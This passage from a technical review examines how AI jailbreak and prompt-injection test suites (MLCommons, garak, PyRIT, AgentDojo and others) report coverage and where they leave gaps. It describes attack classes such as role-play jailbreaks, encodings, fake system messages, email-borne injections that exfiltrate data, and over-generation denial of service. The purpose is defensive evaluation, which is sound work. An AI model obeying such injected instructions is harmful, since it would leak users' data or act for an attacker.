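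With 100 tests, for example, the email suite's builder could give 15 to each of the four classes and put most of the other 40 into email attacks. If attacks succeed at the rates in the table, 15 independent attempts would almost certainly expose the weakness to fake system messages, since the chance that all 15 fail is 0.5^15 ≈ 0.00003. For a class with a survival of 0.90, all 15 would fail about one time in five (0.9^15 ≈ 0.21), and the suite would miss the weakness.

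## What suites say about their own coverage

A customer who wants to weight a suite's results by class first has to know which classes the suite tests. Maple and colleagues write that builders of a benchmark meant to support purchases, release decisions or reports to regulators must explain why they included or excluded each attack and hazard, and what remains uncovered. Their own MLCommons benchmark meets that standard for hazards but only partly for attacks. Some builders of red-teaming tools provide much less, such as a tag that links their tests to an entry in a public list of threats.

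### What the MLCommons benchmark tests

Version 1.0 of the benchmark tests jailbreaks that a user types in a single message without seeing the model's weights or system prompt. Maple and colleagues exclude multi-turn conversations, images and other media, agents that use tools, attempts to extract a system prompt, data poisoning, and attacks on a model's training or weights. A good result is therefore not evidence that an email assistant will ignore instructions hidden in an email.

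The benchmark also omits specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice, which is one of the twelve hazards in AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark that supplies its requests. MLCommons allows a model to give such advice if it adds a disclaimer. Maple and colleagues say they left this hazard out because they think someone who jailbreaks a model has already decided to ignore its disclaimers.

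The statement about attacks is less complete. The MLCommons scheme groups its 17 leaves into eight categories. Maple and colleagues implemented at least one attack from each category. They acknowledge that they didn't cover every leaf, but they don't list the ones they left out. Each of the twelve attacks belongs to one leaf, so the attacks cover between eight and twelve leaves, and at least five leaves have no attack.

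Maple and colleagues built at least one attack in each of eight categories, but they dropped the only attack in the content framing and deception category from their analysis. Their results therefore cover eleven attacks in seven categories and at most eleven leaves. They report both the eight-category coverage and the dropped attack, but a vendor who quoted only the eight-category figure would overstate what the results cover.

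To make the attacks strong, Maple and colleagues compared several documented configurations of each one on about 15 development requests and three models, and kept those that succeeded most often. Some attacks still succeeded less often than in the original papers. Possible reasons include newer models that resist older attacks and different definitions of success. When an attack produced an invalid or incomplete prompt, they substituted a prompt from another attack in the same category. This maintains the number of tests in the category but can move tests from one leaf to another.

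### Results by class

Maple and colleagues selected their 264 requests from a public set of about 12,000. They sent the full set to twelve models and kept the requests that at least two models answered unsafely. For each hazard, they then took the 75 requests that the most models had answered safely, and two reviewers chose 24 that were clear, short and easy to turn into jailbreaks. The final requests are therefore ones that models usually handle safely, not a random sample of harmful requests.

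They chose ten models by number of downloads from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, with at most one model per company in each of two size groups. They lost two when the service that ran them changed its offering. That left three models with up to 31 billion parameters and five larger ones.

The three smaller models, whose mean gap was about 21 percentage points, account for nearly all of the benchmark's overall resilience gap of 7.57 points. If all eight models count equally, the five larger ones must have had a mean gap close to zero, since (8 × 7.57 − 3 × 21) / 5 ≈ −0.5. Maple and colleagues call the difference between the groups preliminary because they tested so few models.

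Success also varied with the class of attack. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and wrappers, which put the request inside a structured format, did so 32.8% of the time. The rates for encodings, direct override commands and two kinds of perturbation (small changes to the request's text) were all between 12.0% and 14.9%. A suite of only encodings would have found less than half as many unsafe responses from these models as a suite of only role-play and template attacks. Some of that difference may come from models that could not decode the requests.

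These rates depend on an automated judge, which Maple and colleagues compared with human labels on 859 responses. The labelled responses came from only ten attacks because the team added two more later, so the check left out at least one of the eleven attacks in the results. The judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Those error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. If they did, even a model that never gave an unsafe answer would have an unsafe-response rate of 37.9%, yet the measured average under attack was only 18.65%. The judge must have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of safe responses in the benchmark than in the labelled sample, so readers can't use the published error rates to correct the results. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the unsafe-response rates as precise.

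### The withheld attack list

Maple and colleagues publish the classification scheme, the scoring rules and each attack category's average success rate across all eight models. They withhold the attack names, the prompts, the code and the record of which attacks they applied to which requests.

One reason is misuse, since a published attack may work on many models and nobody can patch every copy of an open-weight model. The other is that developers could train a model to refuse the known prompts, which would improve its score without making it more robust. Because nobody can withdraw a published result, Maple and colleagues judged each item by the worst harm its release could realistically cause.

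The second reason is less persuasive for the requests, because they come from a public set that developers may already have used in training. MLCommons plans to take future requests from a private set. Secrecy does make it harder for developers to train on the attack prompts.

MLCommons also withholds each model's results by hazard and by attack category, mainly because it cannot yet calculate margins of error that include the judge's mistakes. It expects to publish individual models' results on child sexual exploitation later, since child-safety experts advised that organisations working against such abuse would find them valuable. For indiscriminate weapons, it expects to keep publishing only results pooled across models.

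An outsider can check part of the coverage claim by reading the scheme's public definitions of the categories and confirming that seven of them have published rates. But an outsider can't relabel the attacks, count the tests for each leaf or tell whether the attacks in a category are typical of it. For those checks, MLCommons offers authorised auditors and researchers controlled access to the full records. A member organisation has already reviewed the attack implementations, which is better than relying on the builders' word, though a member is not fully independent.

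MLCommons could also publish the list of tested leaves, with the number of tests in each, without revealing any prompts. Readers could then see which leaves have no tests. The list would show a dishonest developer which mechanisms to train against and which to ignore, but it would give that developer little extra help because all 17 leaves are already public.

MLCommons and other experts have contributed material on responsible disclosure to ISO/IEC 42119-8, part of an international series of standards on testing AI. MLCommons plans further contributions, so other test builders may eventually face similar choices about what to publish.

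### What one tag can hide

A shorter way to state coverage is to tag tests with an entry from a public list. NVIDIA's open-source scanner garak divides its tests into probes, each with a list of tags in its code. All six probes in its "promptinject" module have the tag "owasp:llm01", for OWASP's prompt-injection entry. These probes add a plain malicious command to a request for harmless information and check whether the model repeats a set string.

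Only three of the six run by default, and the others are fuller versions of the same three. A tester who runs this module can therefore report tests for LLM01 after trying a single kind of goal with three strings. The tag also omits the edition of OWASP's list, which its meaning depends on.

Other builders put very different tests under the same entry. Giskard, a company that sells AI testing software, includes Best-of-N and Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) in its list of probes, *Prompt Injection (OWASP LLM 01)*. Best-of-N produces many versions of an attack by randomly scrambling words and changing capital letters, while TAP automatically refines jailbreaks. Both methods search for a text that works, but neither determines how the text will reach the target.

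Jannawar's (2026) master's thesis, *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, gives more detail than a tag. It describes AegisLLM, a suite of 279 prompts in 13 files, and lists the prompt count and OWASP entry for each file. LLM01 has 85 prompts: 25 direct injections, 25 attacks framed as stories or role-play, 25 that use encodings or other obfuscation, and 10 jailbreaks.

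The test software inserts each of these prompts into the request it sends to the target, so none of them tests an instruction hidden in content that the model retrieves. Another 82 prompts test retrieval, but they try to extract restricted documents. For 20 of them, Jannawar planted random marker strings in documents to detect leaks, but the markers contain no instructions. AegisLLM therefore has 85 prompts for LLM01 but, as Jannawar describes it, no tests of indirect injection, which OWASP includes in the same entry.

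Jannawar acknowledges other gaps, saying that prompts cannot test the supply chain or data poisoning and that AegisLLM covers excessive agency and vector database weaknesses only through indirect symptoms. Jannawar doesn't list indirect injection as a gap because LLM01, which includes it, counts as covered. A list of omitted classes doesn't show what is missing within a class, so a builder also needs to state the delivery channels for each class.

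Publishing the counts lets readers find mistakes and overlaps that the five tags alone would not show. Jannawar's summary gives 82 prompts for LLM05, improper output handling, but the files assigned to it contain 112. The difference of 30 equals the number of prompts for harmful and off-topic output. Another 75 prompts count towards both LLM01 and LLM07, the entry for system prompt leakage, so the five main entries total 354 assignments for a suite of 279 prompts.

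Tags from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue can hide just as much. *BLACKICE* (Kaplan, Warnecke and Archibald, 2025) describes a Databricks software package of 14 open-source tools, including garak, Promptfoo and PyRIT. The paper attaches ATLAS numbers to six broad capabilities of the package. AML.T0051, the number for prompt injection, appears beside general injection and jailbreak testing, and again, marked "Indirect", beside injection through untrusted content such as retrieved documents and email.

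This is clearer than a bare LLM01 tag because it lists indirect injection separately. But the mapping doesn't show which of the 14 tools provides each capability, how many tests there are or which techniques they use. Kaplan and colleagues conclude from it that the package as a whole provides "comprehensive coverage" of prompt injection and several other areas. They chose the areas after reading industry guidelines, the results of red-teaming competitions and system cards, in which developers describe their own testing of a model. These sources support the choice of areas but don't show how thoroughly the tools test them.

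### What the tools list

NVIDIA's *Probe reference* lists garak's probes with their goals and marks those that run by default. A separate module covers injections hidden in content, and nine of its 17 probes run by default. The module's probes hide instructions in factual and legal snippets, reports, CVs, internet domain records and texts for translation, but none covers email.

The number of probes is a poor guide to coverage. garak has 20 probes for encoded text, 15 of them on by default, but all 20 are designed to make the model say an encoded payload, and they differ mainly in the encoding. Its nine default probes for hidden injections arguably add more variety, because they change the kind of document and the task.

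Users can also run only a small part of the list. In NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration*, the example run uses two probes and leaves the settings for probe tags and report taxonomy empty. Someone who says "we scanned the model with garak" may have run two probes or more than a hundred. A coverage statement therefore has to include the tool's version and the run's settings as well as the tool's name.

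PyRIT is Microsoft's framework for building attacks. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Scenarios* listed ten ready-made test campaigns, or scenarios, and gave the available attack techniques and default sets of harmful requests for each. A reader can use this to reconstruct much of the grid of hazards and attacks. The "rapid response" scenario, for example, offered ten techniques and seven sets of requests on subjects such as hate, violence and leaked information. The list may have changed since then, because Microsoft released version 1.0 of PyRIT on 24 July and version 1.1 on 4 September, according to *PyRIT Assess*, a page by the consultancy Rubinlake.

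By default, the rapid-response scenario uses at most four requests from each set, or 28 in all. Another scenario, for Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent, offers 25 techniques, most of them encodings or other changes to the characters in a request. By default it uses only the ones Microsoft groups as "easy", with at most four requests from HarmBench. With so few requests, even a technique that works half the time would fail on all four about one time in sixteen.

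None of the ten scenarios is for indirect injection, and the list has no OWASP or ATLAS tags. Users can write their own scenarios, so this is a gap in the ready-made campaigns and not necessarily in what PyRIT can do. Microsoft (2025) makes the much broader claim that the AI Red Teaming Agent enables "end-to-end risk coverage" for agents and other systems. That claim is far less useful than the scenario list because it names no classes or channels that a customer could check.

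*LLM red teaming*, an overview from Promptfoo, another open-source tool, divides threats into a model layer and an application layer. Direct injections and jailbreaks are in the model layer, while indirect injections, misuse of tools and leaks from retrieved documents are in the application layer. This helps a tester choose a target, since testing a model without documents or tools can't show how an application handles the threats in the second layer.

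Promptfoo generates attacks to suit each application, so two users may run quite different tests. A statement of coverage is therefore sound only if it is based on the tests generated for that application.

Promptfoo also distinguishes jailbreaking from injection, but one of its jailbreak examples could count as either. A user persuaded a car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. Under Damianakis and Psounis's definition, this is a direct injection, like the hijacked translation tool. A customer who asks for tests of "jailbreaks" could therefore receive tests for either kind of attack.

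The four tools compare as follows.

| Tool | What the builders list | OWASP or ATLAS labels | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Probes, with goals and default settings | Tags on individual probes | 17 probes, nine on by default |
| Promptfoo | Threats to the model and to the application | None in the overview, though Kaplan and colleagues report that it can test by OWASP category | Listed as a threat to the application |
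| PyRIT | Ten scenarios, with techniques and requests | None in the scenario list | No ready-made scenario |
| BlackIce | Six capabilities of 14 bundled tools | ATLAS numbers on capabilities | Listed, without the tools or the number of tests |

Commercial services can be equally hard to assess. Lakera's *Attack Coverage* describes a red-teaming service from the security company Check Point with 23 default objectives, of which four cover security, eight cover safety, and eleven cover legal, reputational and ethical failures. Nearly all are goals or hazards, such as leaking personal data or offering unauthorised discounts. The attack strategies "include, but are not limited to" five named kinds, so a customer can't establish that any class is missing.

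Lakera is more precise about indirect attacks. Its first indirect strategy delivers the attack through tool results, so a customer with an email assistant can ask whether incoming mail counts as a tool result. The customer should also ask for results by objective, because the overall risk score is the share of all attacks that succeed. If every objective had the same number of tests, a target that failed all the security tests and passed everything else would score only 17%.

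### Setting a minimum before testing

OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends defining minimum coverage before testing an agent: which layers to test, how deeply, and with how many attacks. The layers are the model's reasoning, its use of tools, the infrastructure, and communication between agents. Testers should explicitly report untested threat categories, because OWASP regards gaps in coverage as findings in their own right.

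Setting the minimum beforehand prevents a tester from fitting the scope to the results. Suppose the builder of the email suite plans to test calendar invitations but can't get the tests to work before the deadline. The builder could drop calendar invitations from the description and still call the suite complete, unless a prior commitment required the report to show the omission.

OWASP applies the same rule to applications that retrieve documents. The tester should state which document sources and access restrictions the tests covered, and should report any untested route into the document collection as a finding rather than assume it is safe. OWASP also recommends testing injection through every external source of input, including user messages, retrieved documents, tool outputs and messages from other agents. Single-message tests should be separate from tests of longer conversations, because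 a restriction that holds on the first turn may fail by the tenth.

Several of OWASP's other steps help establish that a class was really tested. For a retrieval system, the tester should put the attack into a document, load it through the normal process and confirm that the system retrieves it before checking whether the model obeys. Otherwise, the tester could mistake a failure to deliver the attack for resistance to it. OWASP also advises including the application's normal filters, repeating each test because responses vary, and using the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as in production.

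OWASP tells testers to remove attacks whose success would be an acceptable risk, and to keep them for later in case circumstances change. This saves effort, but it could create a hidden gap, because a customer may not accept the same risks. The builder should list those attacks as exclusions and give the reason, as Maple and colleagues do for specialised advice.

OWASP doesn't say how many attacks are enough or how to measure depth, so a builder could follow its advice by setting a minimum of one test per class. The minimum needs a justification, such as the lowest attack success rate that the tests should have a good chance of detecting.

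Promptfoo's makers name NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the EU AI Act among the emerging standards, and say that most of the standards they have seen support systematic tests that measure risk before deployment. If a standard requires only testing, a company could meet it by reporting a success rate without listing the classes of attack it tested.

### A declaration for the email suite

The email suite's builder could combine this advice in a short declaration. The example below describes the original 100 tests and uses PIAtlas for attack construction. The reasons and operational details are invented.

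| PIAtlas class | Tests by chat | Tests by email | Reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 90 | 10 | No gap |
| Scenario framing, including role-play | 60 | 0 | The builder assumed that role-play needs a chat |
| Obfuscation | 30 | 0 | The builder expects the mail filter to block encoded text but hasn't checked |
| Structural spoofing, including fake system messages | 0 | 0 | The builder doesn't yet know the format of the application's messages |
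| Social engineering | 0 | 0 | No time to write tests |
| Output coercion | 0 | 0 | No time to write tests |

The counts add up to more than 100 because every jailbreak also contains a command and so has two labels. The rest of the declaration covers the test conditions.

| Item | Declaration |
|---|---|
| Date and version | Suite 1.0, run on 5 October 2026 |
| Target | The email assistant with its production model, system prompt, filters and tools |
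| Scheme | PIAtlas, 2026; several labels per test, assigned by one person |
| Attacker's goals | Harmful content in 90 tests, forwarding mail to a stranger in ten; no tests of altered replies |
| Delivery | Chat messages and the text of incoming emails; calendar invitations and attachments untested because the test account could not receive them |
| Turns | One message or email per test |
| Languages | English only, because the first customers work in English |
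| Attacker's knowledge | Knows that the target is an email assistant; sees neither the system prompt nor the responses |
| Attacker's budget | 100 fixed texts, each sent once, with no changes after a failure |
| Judge | The mail log for forwarding; an LLM for harmful content, with a person checking 30 responses |
| Delivery check | Logs confirm that all ten hidden instructions reached the model |
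| Minimum set beforehand | Ten email tests for each PIAtlas class; met for one class out of six |

A customer can learn far more from this than from "100 tests, OWASP LLM01 covered". Five of the six classes have no email tests, even though email is the channel a stranger can use to reach the assistant. The suite tests two of those five in chat, so a list of tested classes without their channels would hide the missing email tests for those two.

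The customer can use the reasons to decide what to do about each gap. They can easily test the assumption about the mail filter by sending a few encoded messages through it. The missing format may take longer to obtain, but fake system messages could be the assistant's worst weakness. "No time" is an acceptable entry because it doesn't suggest that the assistant is safe from those attacks. If the assistant couldn't open attachments, the builder should mark them as not applicable, but here only the test account prevented the tests, so attachments remain an untested risk.

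The entries on knowledge and budget matter because a fixed set of texts represents a weak attacker. In Jannawar's experiments, targets that resisted the entire fixed library failed within three to five rounds when a program rewrote the attacks using the targets' responses. Those results come from one student's own test systems, but they show why a customer should not read 100 failed attacks as resistance to someone who keeps trying.

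The declaration contains no attack text, so a builder can publish it while keeping the prompts private. It could still help an attacker by revealing which classes nobody has tested. A vendor with a live product might therefore give customers the full version in confidence and publish it after filling the most serious gaps. Leaving the gaps out of the customers' version would defeat its purpose.

The declaration also goes out of date. If the developer replaces the model, changes the system prompt or lets the assistant read calendar invitations, the old results describe a different target. OWASP recommends running the tests regularly, at least before each deployment, and reviewing the choice of attacks each time. The builder should then issue a newly dated declaration, even if the 100 texts haven't changed.

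## Audits made from a suite's documentation

Someone outside the builder's team can draw up a rougher version of such a declaration from a suite's published documentation. Iyer and colleagues did this for six public benchmarks by mapping each one's documented methods onto their grid of four targets and six techniques, without running an attack or a model. They found that three leading benchmarks together cover at most 6 of the 24 cells, or 25%. A customer could repeat the procedure for any well-documented suite. The 25% figure is less reliable, because it depends on what the auditor counts and because benchmarks outside the six already fill some of the empty cells.

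### From a documented method to a cell

The auditor lists every attack method that a benchmark evaluates and matches each one to a leaf of the scheme by name and description. The auditor then looks up the cell for that leaf in the scheme's published data and rates the benchmark's coverage of each cell. Coverage is full if the benchmark has at least five methods in the cell or a test suite dedicated to it. It is partial if the benchmark has one to four methods there and the cell isn't its focus.

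HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark with 510 harmful requests, includes a method called PAIR, in which one LLM refines prompts against another. PAIR and four other HarmBench methods fall in the cell for safety bypass by persuasion, so coverage of that cell is full. Only two HarmBench methods fall in the cross-modal column, which is for attacks that use images, audio or video, so coverage of that column is partial.

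The attacks in InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test agents that use tools, don't correspond to individual leaves, so Iyer and colleagues map the two benchmarks by mechanism and goal instead of using this procedure. Both belong in the indirect-injection column because the attacker hides instructions in content that a tool returns. The attacker's goal determines the row. InjecAgent combines each of 17 user cases with 62 attacks, of which 30 do direct harm and 32 steal data, so its 1,054 tests fall under system hijacking and information exfiltration.

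AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) falls in the same two rows. It simulates office, chat, travel and banking applications in which an attacker might want the agent to transfer money or email out a security code.

| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bypass | HarmBench (partial) | HarmBench | HarmBench | HarmBench (partial) | – | – |
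| System hijacking | – | – | – | – | InjecAgent, AgentDojo | – |
| Information exfiltration | – | – | – | – | InjecAgent, AgentDojo | – |
| Service disruption | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The empty row is for attacks that make a service slow, expensive or useless. The empty column is for attacks on a model's inner workings, such as its activations or next-token probabilities. The benchmarks AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT add nothing to the total because they all fall under safety bypass by obfuscation or persuasion, which HarmBench already covers.

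### Mistakes in the mapping

InjecAgent and AgentDojo occupy the same two cells, although Iyer and colleagues say that the three main benchmarks have no cells in common. Their claim is true only of HarmBench, which shares no cells with the other two. A developer who has run InjecAgent would not fill another cell by running AgentDojo. AgentDojo could still be worth running because the two differ in a way the grid doesn't record. In InjecAgent, the model receives a single malicious tool result, whereas an agent in AgentDojo must choose its tools and finish a task over several steps.

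If the mapping is right, the audit's count of 18 gaps is an upper bound, because adding another suite can only fill empty cells. The paper mistakenly calls its audit a lower bound on the gaps, on the grounds that private suites may cover more cells.

The counts for HarmBench don't add up either. Iyer and colleagues give it 18 methods, but the figures for its four cells are 10, 5, 3 and 2, which makes 20. The discrepancy could affect the result for persuasion, which has exactly the five methods needed for full coverage, and only if two variants of TAP are counted separately. Readers can spot such problems because the mapping lists the methods in each cell, but Iyer and colleagues report no second mapping that would show whether another auditor would reach the same one.

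The rating rule is uneven too. AdvBench is rated "full" for obfuscation with one method, GCG, applied to 520 requests, presumably because that makes it a dedicated suite. HarmBench is rated only "partial" for cross-modal attacks, although it has 110 requests specifically for multimodal attacks.

*AgentAtlas* (2026), an audit of 15 agent benchmarks, gives a benchmark 2 for an aspect of performance if it measures that aspect directly, 1 if its tasks merely involve it, and 0 if it doesn't test it. If this rule were applied to attacks, a suite would get the top score for a cell only if it reported results for that cell. A customer would find this score more useful than a count of methods.

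### A covered cell with no leaves

Five of the grid's cells contain no leaves, yet the audit counts one of them, information exfiltration by indirect injection, as covered. Iyer and colleagues explain that the cell has no leaves because they found no such attack in the papers they collected, although they consider it perfectly possible. For example, a planted document could tell a model to add its system prompt to its answer. They count the cell as covered because they mapped the agent benchmarks by mechanism and goal, without looking up any leaves.

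The literature very likely included these attacks. InjecAgent alone has 544 data-stealing tests (17 × 32), and *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) is devoted to such leaks, using AgentDojo's banking tasks. More likely, the scheme puts them under system hijacking, because an agent usually leaks data by calling a tool. The system-hijacking cell has 45 of the 49 indirect-injection leaves. If the agent benchmarks had to follow the same leaf rule as HarmBench, the exfiltration cell could not count, and the total would be 5 of 24 cells, or 21%.

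### Choosing the denominator

Iyer and colleagues also report coverage weighted by leaves, which is about 80%. The number of leaves in the six covered cells is

78 + 108 + 125 + 53 + 45 + 0 = 409

and 409 / 507 is 80.7%. The first four numbers are HarmBench's cells, the 45 is system hijacking by indirect injection, and the zero is the exfiltration cell. The same grid gives several other percentages.

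| What the auditor counts | Covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| Cells with full coverage | 4 of 24 | 17% |
| Cells that contain leaves | 5 of 19 | 26% |
| Leaves in covered cells | 409 of 507 | 81% |
| Leaves in cells with full coverage | 278 of 507 | 55% |
| Targets | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Techniques | 5 of 6 | 83% |

The 25% is the share of target-and-technique combinations for which at least one benchmark documents a test. The 81% is the share of named attack types that belong to one of those combinations. The benchmarks test a far smaller share of the attack types themselves. For example, HarmBench's 18 methods can match at most 18 of the 364 attack types in its four combinations, or about 5%.

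Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells because the number of leaves reflects how much researchers have written about a subject. Service disruption has only 27 leaves but can still do harm, and hundreds of jailbreak tests don't protect a company against it. This is a good reason to reject the 81% as a measure of safety. But counting cells is also biased, because it gives safety bypass by obfuscation, which has 125 leaves, the same weight as service disruption by obfuscation, which has one.

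Splitting rows or columns can raise the percentage, although Iyer and colleagues argue that splitting can only lower it and that the finding survives changes to the grid. Suppose an auditor divided safety bypass into two rows, one for violence and one for fraud, and HarmBench tested all four of its techniques on both. The benchmarks would then cover 10 of 30 cells, or 33%. Merging columns can also hide a gap. If model internals and obfuscation were one column, coverage would be 6 of 20 cells, or 30%, and the empty column would disappear.

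Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, reach a very different coverage figure, 87%, with a scheme for indirect injection only. The scheme has nine properties with two values each, such as whether the user can see the injected text, whether the attack waits for a condition, and whether it changes what the agent remembers. The nine properties form 36 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values, for a total of 144. Nine benchmarks together test all but 19 of these combinations.

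All nine benchmarks would fit in a single column of Iyer and colleagues' grid. Coverage is also below 87% for the less common attacks. Of the 36 combinations made up only of the rarer values, 15 (42%) are untested. One such combination is an instruction that the user can't see and that takes effect only under some condition.

An auditor should therefore publish the filled-in grid and treat any percentage as a summary of it. A customer can act on knowing that the service-disruption row is empty, but many different sets of gaps could produce the same 25%.

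### Benchmarks outside the six

HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo all date from 2024, and at least one newer benchmark belongs in the empty row. *BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026) tests whether ordinary requests can make models write far too much. Its nine strategies include demands for thousands of items, stories without an end, and full reproductions of long public-domain texts. The study ran 100 prompts per strategy four times on each of nine models, with answers capped at 5,000 tokens, and compared their lengths with those for everyday requests. The strategies produced much longer answers, often up to the limit. A fixed reminder to be concise reduced the problem on most models.

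Iyer and colleagues cite BenchOverflow as evidence that service disruption by instruction is a real threat, but say the cell has no standardised evaluation. Under their own rule, nine methods would count as full coverage of the cell. However, they match the whole benchmark to one of the cell's 13 leaves, requests that generate too many tokens. The other leaves include endless reasoning and distractions that make a model answer wrongly. BenchOverflow measures length, so it would miss an attack that makes answers wrong without making them longer.

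BenchOverflow also fits the cell poorly because strictly following the order of authority wouldn't stop these requests. A user who asks for 1,200 trivia questions isn't overriding anybody's instructions. The defence that works is a limit on length or cost, and the grid has no column for it.

*Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (2025) presents a second, even earlier benchmark, which compares automated attackers that search for short prefixes to keep a model from ending its answer. The paper gives the lack of standardised tests as the reason for building the benchmark. If an auditor treats these prefixes like GCG's token strings, they fill the cell for service disruption by obfuscation.

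AgentDojo arguably also covers part of the row for service disruption by indirect injection. It records the attacker's success and also "utility under attack", the share of cases in which the agent still completes the user's task without harmful side effects. Debenedetti and colleagues treat this as a form of robustness to denial of service, and most of the models they tested lost 10 to 25 percentage points of utility under attack. According to Chang and colleagues, some of AgentDojo's injection templates contain instructions to abandon the user's task. Because AgentDojo checks whether the agent completed the user's task, Iyer and colleagues are wrong that none of the six benchmarks measures whether a task was done correctly.

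These three additions raise the total from 6 cells to 9, or 37.5%. Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that commercial tools may add more. Giskard's *Denial Of Service* page, for instance, lists one probe that tries to make an agent write excessively long answers or use too much computing power, which would count as partial coverage at best.

None of these additions fills the model-internals column. Iyer and colleagues say that testing this column requires access to a model's internals, which ordinary benchmarks lack. But by their own count, only six of the scheme's 507 leaves need access to weights or hardware, so at least 27 of the column's 33 leaves don't. One attack they describe, which a tester could try from outside, adds a string of tokens to a query so that a system choosing between a cheap model and an expensive one picks the expensive one. It rerouted 79% to 91% of queries on a commercial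 service.

### Auditing the email suite

Applied to the email suite, the same procedure credits it with the three cells its builder declared: safety bypass by persuasion, safety bypass by obfuscation, and system hijacking by indirect injection. The suite therefore covers 3 of 24 cells, or 12.5%. Weighted by leaves, coverage is 55%, since the three cells contain 108, 125 and 45 of the 507 leaves. A vendor could quote the higher figure for a suite with only three basic kinds of attack. If the auditor counted each kind as one method and gave no credit for partial coverage, the suite would score zero.

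Some of the remaining 21 cells matter more than others for an assistant that reads, drafts and forwards mail. Instructions that arrive by email belong in the indirect-injection column, so the instructional, persuasion and obfuscation columns cover text that the user types.

| Empty cells | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration by indirect injection | Test first | Any stranger can send an email, and the assistant can read and forward private mail |
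| Service disruption by indirect injection | Test first | An email could make the assistant refuse, stall or skip its work |
| Safety bypass by indirect injection | Test | An email could make the assistant draft abuse or fraud in its owner's name |
| Cross-modal attacks on all four targets | Test if the model receives images; otherwise rule out | An attached picture could contain an instruction |
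| Service disruption by typed text (three cells) | Test briefly | Users could run up the operator's bill |
| Safety bypass by plain instruction | Test briefly | The existing jailbreaks contain commands but don't rely on them alone |
| Exfiltration by typed text (three cells) | Test if the system prompt contains secrets | Users can already read their own mail |
| System hijacking by typed text (three cells) | Rule out while the assistant has only the user's permissions | Users can already forward their own mail |
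| Model internals for all four targets | Rule out attacks that need the weights; ask the model's supplier about the rest | An outside attacker sees only the application |

The exfiltration cell is at the top partly because, as described earlier, a second labeller put the ten emails there instead of under system hijacking. The builder can avoid this dispute by writing tests that each clearly belong to one cell. For example, an email that makes the assistant forward a scam to the owner's contacts hijacks it without leaking anything. An email that makes the assistant copy a private message into a draft reply to the attacker is a leak, even before anyone sends the reply.

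Service disruption by email has had much less attention, but the evidence for it is good. Promptfoo's *LLM Security Database*, from which Iyer and colleagues took their papers, describes an attack in which one planted document makes a model refuse harmless questions. If the assistant searches old mail before it answers, a stranger's email could act as that document. OverThink slows a model by giving it decoy problems to reason about. Iyer and colleagues list it as instructional, but Feiglin and colleagues report that it hides the decoys in outside content and made models up to 46 times slower that way. An email could easily carry such decoys.

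Chang and colleagues allow a labeller to exclude a category only if the target is known to lack the relevant feature. For example, an assistant with no lasting memory can't store a malicious rule for later. If the labeller doesn't have enough information to decide, they enter "insufficient information" and the gap remains. Chang and colleagues also ask benchmark builders to report intentional exclusions and any properties they could not determine.

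For the email assistant, "the model receives no images" would be enough to exclude the cross-modal column. "Attackers rarely use images" could justify testing that column later, but not excluding it. The builder also has to recheck each reason when the product changes. If the assistant gained access to a shared mailbox, a user might trick it into forwarding mail that the user isn't allowed to read, and the three hijacking cells would matter again.

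Excluding cells also raises the coverage figure without adding any tests. Removing the three hijacking cells raises coverage from 3 of 24 cells to 3 of 21 (14%), and also removing the cross-modal column raises it to 3 of 17 (18%). A builder who excluded every untested cell would reach 100%, so the declaration should give the original total and the reason for each exclusion.

### Differences within a cell

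A filled cell shows that somebody documented a test there, but not how good the test is. The documentation also may not show how many different attacks the total represents. LLMail-Inject, a collection from a public contest to attack an email assistant, has 208,095 unique attacks, but Chang and colleagues describe its main setups with four scenarios. Good documentation does allow some checks. Debenedetti and colleagues state that AgentDojo's 629 tests come from pairing 97 user tasks with 27 attacker goals, so a reader can see that there are far fewer goals than tests.

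That total has since grown to over 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). Much of the increase is in the office tasks. The number of attacker goals there has risen from 6 to 14, according to Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* page, which documents a version in a UK government collection of tests. *agentdojo inspect*, a US government extension, added attempts to steal data in bulk and to run code on a remote machine. AgentDojo still occupies the same two cells, so an audit by cells would give the same result for the old and new versions.

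A suite with one badly worded injection would fill the same cells as a suite with better ones, but success rates can vary widely within those cells. When Debenedetti and colleagues attacked GPT-4o, 92% of attempts succeeded in the chat application, but none achieved one goal in the travel application that required both booking an expensive hotel and leaking personal data. Small changes in wording mattered too. An injection that addressed "the user" worked 45.8% of the time, but one that used the wrong name worked only 23.2% of the time. Choosing the best of four wordings for each task raised success by about 10 percentage points over the best single wording.

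The same benchmark and model can give different results in different software. AgentDojo's public leaderboard lists a 47.69% attack success rate for GPT-4o, while Inspect Evals' own version of the benchmark gave 31.4%. Both use the same named attack, but the Inspect Evals version changes how the agent runs and pins the tasks to one version. According to Inspect Evals, the US and UK AI institutes have also developed stronger attacks that are not public. A statement that a model was tested with AgentDojo is therefore incomplete without the version and the attack used.

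Chang and colleagues show how much a cell with full coverage can still miss. They took 40 of AgentDojo's office tests in which GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, had resisted the attack. They had another model rewrite the tests so that each attack depended on a condition, stayed on the subject of the user's task, and changed only the content of an action or answer. Seven of the 40 new attacks succeeded (17.5%). Eight succeeded against MELON, a defence that reruns the agent with the user's task masked and compares its behaviour in the two runs.

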